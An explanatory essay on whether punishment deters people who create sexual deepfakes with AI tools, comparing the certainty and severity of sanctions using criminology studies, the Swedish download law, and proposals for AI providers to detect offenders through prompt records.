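A user who makes fake nude pictures faces a long sentence and, in most cases, a small chance of arrest. A one-in-1,000 chance of 15 years in prison and a one-in-six chance of 33 days both average about five and a half days, but research on crime suggests that the second deters far more people. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the certainty of being caught has a strong deterrent effect, while lengthening already long sentences has little.

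Part of the reason is that people treat a very small risk as no risk and care less about distant years. Suppose a man cares a quarter less about each year in prison than about the one before it. A fifteen-year sentence then counts for about as much as four years that each matter to him as much as the first. Doubling the sentence to thirty years adds only about 1% to the threat, while doubling his chance of arrest would double it. Many offenders also know somebody who got away with the same crime, and few know the maximum sentence.

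The severity of a sanction does have some effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) found that it reduced arrests in that group by 17% to 20%, but required a very large number of prison places.

A Swedish law on illegal music downloads is closer to the case of AI users. From April 2009 it let copyright owners find out who was behind an internet address. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014) found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose. Most of the effect had gone within about six months, probably because people noticed that hardly anyone was being punished. The new British and American offences for sexual deepfakes could lose their effect in the same way if prosecutions remain rare.

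Quick, certain punishment does not always work either. A Hawaiian programme that jailed people on probation for a few days after every violation cut new arrests by more than half in its first trial, but a later experiment in four other states found no overall benefit. People with addictions or few alternatives may not respond to any threat. James Strahler, the Ohio man who harassed women with fake images, continued after local police released him twice. Jailing him for a few days in January 2025 might have spared some of his victims, although it will take his 15 years in prison to stop him.

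AI companies can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than the police can because their services keep records of prompts. American law already requires online providers to report apparent child abuse images they find. A user who runs an open model on a home computer leaves no such record with any company, so stricter monitoring of the large services will also push some of the most determined offenders towards software that nobody monitors.
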